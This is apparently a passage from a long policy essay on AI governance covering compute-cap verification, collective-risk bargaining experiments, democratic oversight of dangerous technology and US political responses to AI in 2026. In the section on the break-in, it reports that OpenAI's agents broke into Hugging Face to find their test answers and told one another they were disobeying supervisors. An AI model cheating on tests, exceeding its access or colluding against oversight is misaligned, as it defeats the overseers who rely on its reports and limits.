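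A cap might also slow the algorithmic progress that undermines it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need computing power to develop and test better algorithms. But developers can improve a model without much more training. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how they can substitute using more computing to run a model for using more to train it. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* adds that training a model to reason can bring large gains with relatively little computing. Kaplan's figures for Anthropic's 2026 models suggest that a 10^26 threshold already misses much of the frontier.

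Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the cap whenever a model reaches a known level of capability with less computing than before. This is sensible, but the experts would learn that the cap was too high only after somebody had trained the model.

### No recall

Discovering a violation late is especially harmful with AI because a trained model is easy to copy. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that a few are enough to run it. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also save many copies during training and store them across many machines.

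A government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival that no copy survived. South Africa was in a better position when it dismantled its six atomic bombs, because the IAEA could compare the remaining uranium with the production records. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of a model an unsolved problem.

Releasing a dangerous model's weights to the public is worse. Barnett classes it as almost impossible to reverse, since anyone with a small cluster could run the model and inspectors could not find them all. If a developer has shared the weights with only a few people, the authorities might prevent further sharing but could not confirm that they had.

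Most released models have not caused a catastrophe, and they are useful partly because people can copy them. But once a model has been copied, a developer who misjudged it cannot correct the mistake by withdrawing it, and people may later find ways to make it more dangerous. Barnett concludes that governments should act before training ends.

### Three inspections or seven

Even with better equipment, governments would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Daley describes how the United States and the Soviet Union failed to do so in 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven.

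Suppose the instruments recorded 20 suspicious tremors in a year, one of them caused by a bomb. Inspectors choosing at random would find it 15% of the time with three visits and 35% of the time with seven. Scientists could calculate these odds, but it took political judgement to decide whether a 35% risk of being caught would deter a government from testing, and whether the improvement was worth letting in more foreigners who might be spies. The two governments also disagreed about procedures and the wording of the treaty. They ended up banning only the tests they could detect from a distance.

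Opponents of a full ban also used real technical doubts. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was difficult, but opponents assumed the easiest conditions and argued that any remaining chance of cheating was too much. Daley expects the same argument over AI, because somebody will always be able to describe a hidden cluster that inspectors might miss.

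Better monitoring can make agreement harder as well as easier. Records that show how a company uses its chips may also show how quickly it runs experiments, or how fast its country could mobilise computing power in a war. A government that fears this will restrict access, and its rival will then be less sure of its compliance and demand more. Daley wants inspection systems that reveal whether a state is complying and as little else as possible, and that let the state check what the inspectors have collected. No one yet knows whether a system like this can be built to work against a hostile government.

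Better detection technology did eventually make it harder to cheat on a nuclear test ban. A network of about 300 sensor stations detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests, so a dispute over whether to allow three inspection visits or seven would matter less today. But the comprehensive test ban that the network serves, opened for signature in 1996, has still not entered into force, and some governments have not signed it.

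In Daley's own example, the United States and China would agree to declare large training runs in advance and let monitors check them. Neither would have to stop, so this agreement would be easier to accept than a cap. If the monitors missed something, a government would lose some warning time. The same failure might be fatal under a ban on superintelligence, so a ban needs much stronger verification.

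### Trials that could settle the dispute

Governments could answer many of these questions by experiment, without first agreeing on a treaty. A government could hide clusters of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 chips on its own territory and ask an ally's intelligence service to find them. If the searchers regularly found clusters of 1,000 chips, inspectors could enforce a much lower cap than the satellite tests suggest. If they missed clusters of 10,000, enforcing even a cap of 10^26 would depend on the chip registry.

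Another trial could take place in a data centre whose owner agreed to help. One team would try to hide a forbidden training run among declared work while inspectors looked for it, and a third team would try to get commercial secrets from the inspectors' records. The organisers should count false alarms as well as missed runs, because governments would soon ignore a system that accused honest companies every month.

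Neither trial would show what rivals would accept from each other. American and Chinese inspectors would have to visit each other's data centres to find that out, perhaps starting with ones of little military value. A good precedent is the 1988 exchange in which American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear explosion in Kazakhstan and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. The two governments had been arguing for years over how to verify a limit on the size of such tests, and they agreed on inspection rules in 1990.

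Daley cites another group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing methods later adopted in the comprehensive nuclear test ban. AI is changing too fast for that, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing, which could begin with separate national exercises or unofficial ones. If Washington and Beijing could not agree on access to one unimportant building for a trial visit, they would be unlikely to admit inspectors to the sites that matter.

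## What experiments show about representatives facing a shared danger

Even if inspectors could enforce a limit on AI, governments would have to agree on one first, and politicians would have to defend the bargain to voters. Researchers have studied this kind of bargaining in laboratories, mostly with climate change in mind. They give volunteers real money and warn them that they will probably lose it unless the group pays enough to prevent a disaster. Some experiments compare people playing for themselves with people playing on behalf of others.

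### The collective-risk dilemma

In a collective-risk dilemma, the members of a group risk losing their money unless their payments reach a target. The usual version has six players with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, and everyone can see who paid what. If the account reaches €120 by the end, the players keep whatever they have left. If it doesn't, they have a 90% chance of losing what they have left.

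Suppose five players have each paid €20, an equal share of the target. The sixth can pay the last €20 and keep €20 for certain, or refuse and have a 10% chance of keeping €40. Refusing is worth €4 on average, so paying is much better. If the chance of loss is p, refusing is worth €40 × (1 − p) on average, which is less than €20 whenever p is above one half.

At a 90% risk, a player who pays nothing keeps €4 on average if the group misses its target, so a player would gain by paying anything less than €36 to rescue the group. Every player therefore has a reason to hold back and hope the others will pay more than their share. Pessimism can also be self-fulfilling, because a player who expects the others to pay nothing has no reason to pay when one person's €40 cannot reach the target.

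### Adding representatives

Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016), in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, recruited 630 students from five German universities and formed 15 groups of each of three kinds:

- Six people played for themselves, with a target of €120.
- Eighteen people played for themselves, with a target of €360.
- Eighteen people formed six "countries" of three. One member of each country decided how much of its €120 to pay towards a target of €360, and the three shared what was left equally.

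An equal share was €20 per person in every group. Each group played three games, with new money each time. A computer picked the representatives at random for the first game. Before each later game, each country's members could keep their representative or elect another, and in most groups they first wrote short election promises.

| Groups that reached the target, out of 15 | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
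|---|---|---|---|
| Six individuals | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Eighteen individuals | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Six representatives | 5 | 9 | 10 |

In the first game, 60% of the groups of six individuals reached the target, but only 33% of the groups with representatives did. Elections cannot explain this gap, because nobody had voted yet. Milinski and colleagues suggest that people become more competitive when they act for others who are watching, as earlier psychological research had found. The sample is small, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. Firmer evidence is that the representatives paid significantly less towards their target than the six individuals did.

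After the first game, voters made matters worse by keeping representatives who had paid significantly less than those they replaced. After the second game this was only a tendency, but candidates who promised to pay less than their share won more often than expected from their number, and they generally kept their promises. Re-elected selfish representatives stayed selfish in 34 of 42 cases.

People who had promised to be fair gave 79% of their votes to fair candidates, and people who had promised to be selfish gave 71% of theirs to selfish ones. The electorate was divided, and the selfish side won more than its share of the seats, so its success does not mean that most voters wanted someone selfish.

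### What "extortion" means here

Milinski and colleagues call a player selfish if he or she pays less than an equal share. Such players appeared in all but one of the 135 games. The researchers describe this behaviour as extortion, although nobody could make threats during a game. An extortioner consistently pays less than the others, but still leaves them better off covering the shortfall than letting the group fail.

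Suppose one of six players, the extortioner, always pays half of what the others pay on average. To reach €120, the other five have to pay €21.82 each, and the extortioner pays €10.91. The five keep about €18 each and the extortioner keeps €29. The five may resent this, but if they refuse to cover the gap, they can expect only a few euros each. Milinski and colleagues prove that a player can achieve this result by paying, in each round, a fixed fraction of the others' average payment in the round before.

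In one group of six, three selfish players paid €44 between them instead of €60, and the other three paid €76. The selfish players kept about €25 each and the generous ones about €15. In another group, five selfish players paid €80 in total, the sixth player paid €22, and the group missed its target.

The representatives recovered from their poor start because fair players raised their payments over the three games, while selfish players hardly changed theirs. This may also explain why the representatives tended to do better than 18 individuals in the later games. Each of six representatives can easily follow what the others are doing, and one generous representative controls enough money to close a large gap. Among 18 people, each person's payment matters less, and Milinski and colleagues found no significant tendency for fair players to make up for selfish ones.

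The researchers expect representatives to have a much greater advantage in real countries, where the alternative would be millions of people acting separately. This is speculation, and even the lead of ten groups to seven in the third game was not statistically significant. Over all three games, the representatives paid the least relative to their target.

Milinski and colleagues also conclude, with some unease, that extortion helps to prevent the disaster because it pushes fair players to give more. The evidence for this is weaker, because nearly every group had selfish players and there was no comparison with groups that had none. Fair players may have given more in later games simply because they had watched their group fail.

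### Delegates that cannot change their minds

A computer program can also act for someone, and it has no incentive to seek re-election. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), 90 people each chose one of five simple programs to play the six-player game for them. One program paid the maximum in every round, and another paid only if the others had not paid too much in the round before. Of the 15 groups, 13 reached the target, compared with 8 of 12 groups of people who played for themselves. When participants set a program's rules themselves, 7 of 8 groups succeeded.

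The likely reason is that participants had to commit before seeing what anyone else paid, so they could not stop paying halfway through if they felt cheated. But two more failures among the 15 groups would have cut their success rate from 87% to 73%, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. In an earlier account of the experiment, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021) also acknowledge that most participants were students and that the experiment tested only a high risk.

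The benefit disappeared in mixed groups of three people and three programs, and 11 of the 16 groups succeeded. In the mixed groups that failed, 80% of the people thought humans had paid more than the programs, although the programs had paid slightly more. Most people who had used a program said they would rather play for themselves next time.

A larger experiment found that delegation could do harm. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) describes a game played by 460 people in groups of four. The chance of loss was reduced to 50%, where paying a last €20 and refusing are worth the same. When players could choose among five payments in each round, 91% of the groups playing for themselves reached the target, compared with about half of those using programs. With three possible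 payments, the success rates did not differ significantly.

The programs were set to pay roughly the right total but often missed it, because nobody could correct them during the game. People playing for themselves could see how much was still missing and pay it. But after a failure, people who used programs raised their payments, while groups without programs tended to give up in the second game. A fixed commitment therefore seems to help when the main danger is a quarrel, but can hurt when the group has to hit an exact target.

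Studies with human delegates also give mixed results. In *Delegation and public pressure in a threshold public goods game* (2019), İriş, Lee and Tavoni had small teams elect delegates to play a similar game. Delegation slightly reduced payments, and messages from teammates reduced them further, because delegates tended to follow the less ambitious of two suggestions. Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani (2020) studied a game in which several projects each needed a minimum sum, so players could fail by spreading their money across too many of them. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite this study as evidence that a delegate can help people coordinate, but the benefit appeared only when the delegate had to spend the money on projects that were good for the group.

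These results suggest that pressure from constituents, more than delegation itself, makes representatives contribute less. If so, a negotiator with firm instructions to reach an agreement could do better than one who has to satisfy constituents at home after every round.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Players in all these games knew exactly how much they needed to pay. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when they do not. They put 400 students into groups of ten, in which each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Each chip bought returned €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Players could first propose a group total and say how many chips they meant to buy, but neither was binding.

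When the players knew the threshold was 150 chips, 8 of 10 groups reached it. When they knew the threshold but were told only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups reached it. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, no group bought enough to be sure of avoiding the loss, whether or not the players knew its size. In the groups that knew the loss but not the threshold, the average proposal was 166 chips, individual promises added up to about 158, and the players bought 77.

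Uncertainty about the threshold causes the collapse because it makes a single chip worth less to a player than its €1 price. When the threshold is known, the last chip needed saves every player €15. When it could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, each additional chip in that range reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to each player, or €0.20 including the €0.05 the chip returns to each of them. The ten players together gain €2 from the chip, so the group would still be better off if everyone kept buying.

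In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg looked for the point at which cooperation fails. An individual gains from buying another €1 chip only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than 15 / (1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. The results fit this limit closely.

| Possible threshold | Value to one player of another €1 chip | Groups certain of safety, out of 10 |
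|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 8 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 |

Better information might therefore restore cooperation, but it would have to be very good. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, with groups of six players who had $40 each and ten rounds to pay. When players knew that the threshold was $120, 90% of groups reached it. When the threshold could be anything from $0 to $240, only 30% of groups paid $120, the average of the possible values.

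Other groups began with the same wide range but received a warning halfway through. A warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156 made little difference. When the warning narrowed it to between $108 and $132, the share of groups that paid $120 rose to 70%. With ten groups of each kind, this increase was not statistically significant, though payments in the second half of the game rose significantly. Only 20% of these groups paid the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety.

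Players in these experiments knew how likely each possible threshold was, but in real life people may not. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that not knowing these odds made cooperation even harder, though *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that other studies have found no significant effect.

### Paying to learn the risk

The size of the risk can be uncertain too. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, November 2026) presents a theoretical model in which the chance of loss varies at random between 0 and 100%. Some of the imaginary players always contribute, some never do, and others pay a fee to learn the risk and contribute only if it exceeds a personal limit. Over time, players tend to copy those who earn more.

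Informed players increased cooperation when the fee for information was low and they were willing to act on a fairly small risk. With a limit of 20%, for example, groups reached their target more often than they would have without informed players. With a limit of 60% or 80%, groups did worse because the informed players usually learned that the risk was below their limit and contributed nothing. At these higher limits, raising the fee improved cooperation because fewer players bought the information.

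Zhou and colleagues assume that players who pay the fee learn the risk without error. No government can get an estimate this exact for AI, but the model shows why better risk assessments might not lead to action. A government that would accept a limit on AI only if the chance of disaster were above 50% could receive an accurate estimate of 20% and reject the limit.

### How much carries over to AI

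The finding about uncertain thresholds is the most relevant to AI. Nobody knows how capable a model must be before its developers lose control of it, or how much training that would take. The range of possible thresholds is far wider than in any of these games. The experiments suggest that governments relying only on fear of the disaster would set ambitious goals, promise less than those goals require and do less than they promise. Barrett and Dannenberg did not tell their players that the game was about climate change, so attitudes to the climate cannot explain the result.

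A treaty could set an exact limit on training compute, but the danger threshold would still be unknown. A country that trained a model slightly above the limit would probably suffer no harm, and everyone would know it. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest adding a penalty that does not depend on nature. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, for example, restricts trade in the relevant chemicals with countries that stay out. If losing trade costs a country more than it can gain by free-riding, it will want to join as long as others do. This supports the trade penalties in Trager's plan for an AI standards body, if members are willing to impose them on powerful countries.

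The representatives' recovery in later games is less relevant to existential risk. Their groups failed, received new money and tried again, which would be impossible after human extinction. The first game is the better guide to such a risk, but the computer had chosen the representatives in that game, so the experiment never tested elected representatives who were facing the danger for the first time. The later games are a better guide to smaller AI accidents, because governments can learn from them.

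Countries may also be unable to compensate for one that doesn't cooperate. In the laboratory game, a generous player can pay what a selfish one withholds. But if five countries stop trying to build superintelligence and a sixth builds it, the five cannot make up for this by restraining themselves further. Other parts of AI governance are more like the game, since a few rich governments could pay for most of the world's safety research or inspection equipment.

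Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2012), in *Averting group failures in collective-risk social dilemmas*, modelled a target so high that all five members of a group had to contribute. Cooperation died out when narrowly missing the target was nearly as risky as doing nothing, but survived when the risk fell gradually as more members contributed. Limits on AI may be easier to sustain if partial compliance also makes people safer, for example by reducing the number of dangerous training runs.

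The games leave out much of the rivalry between states. A selfish player ends up with more money but cannot use it to dominate the others, whereas a country that keeps developing AI while its rivals pause might gain power over them. Players also see every payment immediately, and no inspectorate could track AI development that completely or quickly. Both differences probably make cooperation harder outside the laboratory. But governments can talk for months and tie a deal on one issue to a deal on another, which the players could not do.

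Most of the games also gave players equal resources, but Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which the software made three players pay the maximum in the first three rounds while the other three paid nothing. This left the second three much richer, but they kept paying less. Groups did much better when players could announce what they intended to pay, because the rich could promise to make up for their advantage and the poor were willing to trust them. This is mildly encouraging for talks between countries with very different amounts of computing power.

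Finally, everyone in the laboratory knew the chance of loss the experimenters had chosen, such as 90%. If some of the six players in the original game had believed that a 90% chance was only 10%, these sceptics would have paid at most €4 each. With one sceptic, the other five could still reach €120 by paying €23.20 each. With three, the other three would have to pay €36 each, and rescuing the group would no longer be worth it to them. An agreement between the United States and China has only two parties, so a single sceptical government would be half the group.

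## What elected politicians have done about AI, nuclear and biological risk

Elected representatives may handle a shared danger badly, but in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) the American political scientist Robert Dahl rejected the idea of leaving the decision to people who understand the technology instead. He did so even though he thought voters had very little say over the bomb.

### Guardians or voters

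Dahl called rule by a specially qualified minority, such as Plato's philosopher-kings, "guardianship". He thought nuclear weapons were the best modern case for it, because few subjects are so complicated and none matters more. Decades earlier, in 1953, he had written that the political processes of democracy "do not operate effectively" for atomic energy (Arms Control Wonk, 2016).

In *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture taken from the book, Dahl argues that guardians would need good moral judgement, technical knowledge and the will to serve the public instead of themselves. Nuclear experts have no special claim to good moral judgement. Whether a government may threaten to kill millions of civilians to prevent a war and when it should surrender are moral questions. Generals and weapons designers have no training in such questions, and Dahl suspects their work may even dull their moral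 sense.

Experts' technical judgement is also less reliable than it looks. Each expert knows one field, and much of their advice rests on untested assumptions about how the world works. When American planners put several separately aimed warheads on each missile, critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and by the time of the lecture the Pentagon wanted both sides to return to single warheads.

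Dahl asks the reader to choose between two strategies. One has a good chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but would leave virtually no Americans alive if it failed. The other is more likely to fail, but the resulting war would kill about a quarter of the population. If the chances of failure are 10% and 40%, expected deaths are the same under both strategies, at about a tenth of the population. Experts can help estimate the chances, but they can't tell a country how much extra risk of war to accept to avoid extinction.

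Finally, a democracy can take back the power it delegates to officials, whereas only a revolution could remove guardians. Dahl concludes that experts should advise but remain under democratic control.

Dahl's objections are a strong argument against handing over power permanently, but few people propose that for AI. The more realistic proposal is an expert agency whose powers the legislature can withdraw, like a drug regulator or a central bank. Such an agency could respond faster than a legislature, which can take years to pass a bill while frontier models change every few months. Officials who never face an election can also accept immediate drawbacks to prevent a disaster that might come after the next election. His objections are compatible with such an agency if elected politicians decide how much risk it may allow.

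They apply more directly to the unelected heads of AI companies, who already make many of these decisions. According to Schaefer (1986), in *Review of Dahl, Robert. Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl believed that Western countries already lived under guardianship in practice, and that the remedy was a better-informed public.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore makes a similar case for AI in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act on AI. Landemore objects that their statement mentioned the public only as a beneficiary. She would start with a worldwide consultation through popular chatbots, some of which have about a billion monthly users. Live online discussions and citizens' assemblies would then correct and replace the consultation's first draft. Landemore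 acknowledges that the models might distort people's answers when summarising them. The companies that own the models would also have an interest in the result.

Voters disagree about who should oversee AI. In a December 2025 poll, 28% chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

### How Congress handled the bomb

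Congress came closest to guardianship with atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly on material for bombs and reactors and classified whole categories of nuclear knowledge by default, according to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* in Issues in Science and Technology. It also set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of nine senators and nine representatives. Bills on atomic energy went to this one committee, which the commission had to keep "fully and currently informed".

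Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy came to know the subject well, but they tended to become enthusiasts for it. The committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, pressed President Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, and the committee promoted the reactors whose safety it was supposed to oversee. Congress abolished it in 1977. Secrecy made outside criticism harder. Officials leaked damaging allegations about scientists who had lobbied for civilian control, and often kept the evidence from the scientists' lawyers.

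Congress never gained much say over the use of nuclear weapons. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, van Buuren explains that Congress shapes the arsenal through the defence budget, but the president alone can order a launch. The usual reason given is that a president may have only minutes to respond to incoming missiles. Van Buuren points out that this doesn't apply to a first strike. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide whether to launch one if the Soviet Union attacked Europe. Similarly, an official may need to shut down an AI model within hours, but a legislature has time to decide in advance what developers may train.

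Legislators have sometimes acted on a nuclear danger before a disaster. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar proposed paying to secure and dismantle its weapons. A larger aid plan had just failed because members feared voters would resent it. Nunn and Lugar invited colleagues to a breakfast briefing by a Harvard researcher, and days later the Senate approved their plan by 86 to 8. The programme helped remove all nuclear weapons from Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine by 1996. There was little public demand for it, but the cost was modest, up to $400 million in the first year, and no powerful American industry stood to lose.

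Treaties are harder to approve because they need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 in 2010, but a majority voted against the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999.

### Germs and the power of the purse

Congress left most oversight of risky biology to the agencies that pay for it. After the Asilomar conference, the National Institutes of Health issued rules in June 1976 for experiments that join DNA from different organisms, but the rules bound only the researchers it funded. In 1977 Congress considered bills to cover everyone else. Biologists lobbied against them, and none passed. Congress passed a stricter law on dangerous pathogens in 2002, after someone had killed five people by mailing anthrax spores.

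Funding rules can change quickly because they don't need a vote in Congress. The US executive branch paused funding for some gain-of-function research in 2014 and resumed it in 2017. Because funding rules are so easy to reverse, they give little lasting protection.

City politicians went further than Congress. On the evening the 1976 federal rules came out, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on DNA research at Harvard and MIT. The city set up a review board of scientists, doctors, officials and other residents, which met in public twice a week that autumn to hear researchers explain their experiments. If the board could not agree on rules that satisfied the city council, the council might ban the work. In February 1977 Cambridge adopted a stricter ordinance than the federal rules. It created a city biohazards committee and required regular laboratory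 inspections.

Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, which supports Dahl's view that non-experts can make sensible decisions about a technical danger if someone informs them. But the main worry in Cambridge was a local accident, and the city could inspect every laboratory within its limits. A city council has far less power over a model that a company trains in another state.

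### Eight committees for one bill

AI developers are private and do not need federal grants to train models, so Congress cannot use funding to steer them. Responsibility for AI is also spread across many committees. In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page draft law covering research, cybersecurity, teaching, jobs and the safety of the largest models. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The sponsors split it up, and the House Science Committee approved 11 bills in July. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which went to a different committee. None of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow."

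Lobbying adds to the delay. OpenAI and other companies publicly welcome sensible rules but have sometimes privately warned against rules they consider too burdensome, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Anthropic often asks for stricter rules than its competitors want.

### What legislators say and know

In January 2026 an independent researcher tried to record what every member of Congress had said about AI. One language model searched the web for their public statements. Another scored each member on how seriously they took AI that could match people at most mental work, how much they worried about existential risk, and how much they focused on competition with China.

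The search found no substantial statement from 151 of the 535 members of Congress. Only about 20 seemed to take very advanced AI seriously, and about a third of those worried mainly about losing a race with China. Interest in such AI did not follow party lines, although the members most worried about existential risk were mostly Democrats. Three of the most worried had technical training, including Bill Foster, a physicist who used neural networks in the 1990s.

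These figures are rough. The researcher checked many of the quotations and some of the scores, and called the scores noisy. A member's public record may understate their knowledge if they have said nothing, or overstate it if they have given a dramatic quotation. The results also predate the events that made AI a major political subject later in the year.

In April a House subcommittee held a discussion with AI executives and academics. Members asked about sexual images made with AI, civil servants putting sensitive data into chatbots, and data centres' energy use. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said he didn't "have faith in this institution" to set sensible limits, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), published by Rep. Dave Min's office.

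An employee of the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, and reported that roughly four in five were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of chatbots. By December 2025 the group said that more than 100 had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. It has since taken the same approach with legislators in Canada and the United States. These accounts come from the campaign itself, and politicians who accept such a meeting are probably more receptive than their colleagues. Supporting a statement is also much easier politically than voting for a law that a large industry opposes.

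### The break-in and the resignation

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI's agents had been looking for the answers to their test assignment and acknowledged in messages to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors.

Two days later, members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The break-in cannot have prompted most of the FRONTIER Act, because its sponsors had published the draft in June. It had a clearer effect on later proposals. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited the break-in on 9 September when they announced a bill to develop standards for tracking and controlling AI agents, according to WLRN. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the break-in through a subcommittee on disaster management.

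By then another warning had spread much further. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. According to Common Dreams, Coxon wrote that many colleagues privately feared that superhuman systems could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Several other current and former researchers at leading companies publicly agreed that the danger was serious.

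Politicians responded within a day. Representative Ro Khanna called for an AI regulator like those for nuclear energy and aircraft. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. Senator Ted Cruz said on television that "this is scary stuff", but also shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that support liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to resign was personal.

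House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. The House had one more week of work before leaving for the election campaign. On 14 September, President Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

By early December Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But Trahan was rewriting it, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The changes included new audit and disclosure rules for AI systems that help build their successors, as Lau and colleagues reported. AP found no consensus on which ideas would go into a final law, or on whether that law should override state rules.

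Other AI bills moved faster. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect households from some of the electricity costs of data centres. After a scandal over links between Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, House leaders of both parties supported adding chip export limits to the annual defence bill. Electricity prices and competition with China were familiar subjects that already had committees and organised supporters.

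### What voters want

American voters wanted slower AI development well before 2026. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, was polling on the subject by July 2023, when 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans held that view in September 2026. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute also tested how people's answers depended on the alternatives it offered.

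| Poll | People asked | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023, in Axios | 1,001 voters | Slow AI down or speed it up? | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Should the most powerful AI systems have a guaranteed off switch? | 86% agree, 6% disagree |
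| Same poll | Same | Mandatory safety standards or no regulation? | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |
| Same poll | Same | Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI? | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| Same poll | Same | A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AP-NORC, September 2026, in the Los Angeles Times | US adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
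| Data for Progress, September 2026, in Common Dreams | More than 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI for now and ban superintelligence permanently? | 68% support, 25% oppose |

Support for a ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. Data for Progress asked only whether people supported or opposed the proposal by Sanders and Casar, so the 68% who supported it probably include many who would have preferred standards. The 86% support for an off switch may also be overstated, because people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and the question mentioned no drawbacks and did not explain how the switch would work.

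Voters also want things that may conflict. In a September survey of 2,051 adults, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most wanted AI development slowed but very few wanted it stopped. Most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Supporters of a treaty and supporters of a race could therefore both cite the survey.

### Whether concern moves votes

The Democrats' victory in November 2026 gave them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This is the best evidence that AI mattered in the election, but because the question combined AI with data centres, voters who fear human extinction and voters who dislike the noise from a nearby data centre could have given the same answer.

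Opposition to data centres was more about local effects than existential risk. Voters approved limits on them in 40 of 41 local ballots, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. When its researchers asked 1,000 adults in August to explain their views on data centres in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. Opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote for a Democrat, even after the researchers controlled for party and ideology. But a survey taken at one time cannot show that the issue changed how they planned to vote, since some may have adopted the position of a candidate they already liked.

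Other issues still mattered more than data centres to many voters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important one. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that Wisconsin voters polled before the election ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

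A new group called Irreplaceable is modelling its campaign for a halt to frontier AI on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, which wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. In November 1982 voters backed a freeze in eight of the nine states where it was on the ballot, and the House passed a resolution for one in 1983. President Reagan opposed it and still won 49 states in 1984. But he also began to speak more about reducing the nuclear danger, and in 1987 he signed a treaty banning a whole class of missiles. The freeze movement probably influenced this change, so a public campaign can affect policy even if few people choose a candidate based on the issue.

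### Campaign money

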